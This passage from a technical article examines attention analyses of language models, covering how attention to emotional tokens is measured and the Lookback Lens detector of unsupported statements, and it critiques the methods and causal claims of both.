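The two figures give different impressions. Suppose a message has 20 tokens, five of them emotional. Each emotional token would then get about 0.45% of the attention, and each other token in the message 0.24%. Together, the five emotional tokens would get 2.2%, much less than the reply so far gets. Neither figure shows that the model neglects the user, because many messages are only a sentence or two, while the system prompt has about 45 words plus formatting. Leaving out the first token, which is probably an attention sink, would raise the message's share from 5.8%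 to 8.9%.

Measured attention also depends on the layer. Attention to emotional tokens peaked at 7.5% in layer 13, and the next highest values were in layers 10, 11, 14 and 15. A study of layer 13 alone would report more attention on the emotional tokens than the whole message gets on average.

Layers 8 to 17 are also where a simple classifier identified the emotion most accurately from the model's internal vectors, with a peak at layer 11. Bollepally and colleagues see this overlap as a sign that the model attends to emotional content in the layers that represent it most clearly.

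However, they used layer 11 to decide which tokens were emotional. They calculated a direction for each emotion by subtracting the average vector of all their example texts from the average for that emotion. A token counted as emotional if its layer-11 vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.10 with the direction for the message's emotion. By that layer, a full stop's vector may contain information about the whole sentence, so the full stop could count as emotional too. Tokens late in the message are more likely to contain such information, and they are also closer to the reply, which may increase the attention they get.

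The system prompt also asked the model to rate how emotional the user's situation was on a scale of 1 to 5, which may explain the extra attention to emotional tokens. It would help to analyse the decoding steps that generate the reply separately from those that generate the rating, and to try a system prompt that doesn't mention emotion. Another control would be to ask about something else, such as where the event happened, and see whether place names then get the extra attention.

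Bollepally and colleagues did not intervene on attention, and they say explicitly that their results aren't causal evidence. To test for a causal effect, they could block the emotional tokens and compare the effect on the reply with the effect of blocking other words in the message that get similar attention. Their comparison of messages and replies suggests that a model can attend to an emotion without expressing it. In 77% of cases, the reply was less similar to the emotion's direction than the message was, though a calm answer to an angry message may well be appropriate.

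### Attention to the source and unsupported statements

Models that summarise a text or answer questions about it sometimes add details that the text doesn't contain. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, proposed that this happens more often when a model attends to its own words rather than to the text. For each head, they calculate a lookback ratio:

C / (C + G)

C is the average weight on a prompt token, and G is the average weight on a generated token. If r is G / C, as in the formula for dilution, the lookback ratio equals 1 / (1 + r). Under uniform attention r is 1, so the ratio stays at 0.5 however long the answer gets. If all the tokens outside the 100-token instruction were generated text, the lookback ratio would rise from 0.20 to 0.44 while the raw share fell.

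The lookback ratio doesn't remove the effect of attention sinks. Suppose a 500-token prompt gets 90% of a head's attention, including 80% on its first token, and 100 generated tokens get the other 10%. The lookback ratio is 0.64, but excluding the first token lowers it to 0.17. A head can therefore have a high ratio because it is nearly inactive rather than because it is reading the source.

Chuang and colleagues collected 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and in a check of 70 summaries its judgements agreed with people's 97% of the time. The researchers averaged each head's ratio over a passage and trained a logistic regression on the averages from all 1,024 heads. The table shows the AUROC with known passage boundaries and with fixed windows of eight tokens.

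| Trained on | Known passages, same task | Known passages, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 91.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Summaries | 88.8 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 66.0 |

The detector transferred well between tasks with known passages, but much less well with windows, which are closer to how it would work in practice. A detector based on the model's layer 28 vectors scored higher on windows from its training task, at 95 to 97, but only 58 or 59 on the other task. The attention ratios seem to depend less on the task, even though they contain less information.

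The detector's regression treats a low lookback ratio as a sign of an unsupported statement for some heads, and a high ratio as a sign of one for others. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, the detector scored 75.4 using only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients, 74.4 using the 100 most negative, and 82.8 using the 100 largest in magnitude, whatever their sign. Chuang and colleagues suspect that some heads keep the answer faithful to the source while others keep it consistent with itself. Individual signs are hard to interpret in a regression on many correlated heads, but the result is a good reason not to average the ratio over heads, because opposite patterns could cancel.

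The result also depends on the choice of layer. In the same transfer test, layers 13 to 16 scored 81.2 on their own, while the last four layers scored 66.4. Researchers who measured attention only in the last four would have found a much weaker signal.

A detector trained on one model can't be applied directly to another, because their heads don't correspond. To use the 7-billion-parameter model's detector on the 13-billion version, Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same answers and fitted a linear map from the larger model's 1,600 heads to the smaller one's 1,024. On known passages from question answering, the transferred detector scored 80.6, compared with 93.3 for one trained on the larger model. When the task changed as well, it scored 73.5 and 78.2.

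Later results were more mixed. Matys and colleagues retrained Lookback Lens, an earlier detector, to compare it with *AggTruth*, and the retrained detector's worst score was barely better than chance. *LEMON* (2026), a method for monitoring new models without training on them, describes the same ratio and sets G to zero for the first generated token. The ratio is then 1 in every head at that step, whatever the model attends to, so very short answers need separate treatment.

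The model computes its attention before choosing the next word, so the ratio can't show which of several possible words the source supports. Chuang and colleagues therefore sampled eight continuations of eight tokens each and kept the one the detector scored highest. This raised the share of correct summaries on XSum, another set of news articles, from 49.0% to 58.6%. The result shows that the detector can select better text, but not that low attention caused the errors. A detector that compares the texts without using attention raised the share to 59.0%.

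Chuang and colleagues left direct changes to attention for future work. To test the causal claim, researchers could block attention to the source only at the steps where the model writes a supported statement, as in the procedure for quoted figures, and see whether it starts to invent details. They could then increase attention to the source just before an unsupported statement and see whether the error disappears. Because some heads have the opposite sign, changing all of them in the same direction might make the answer worse.
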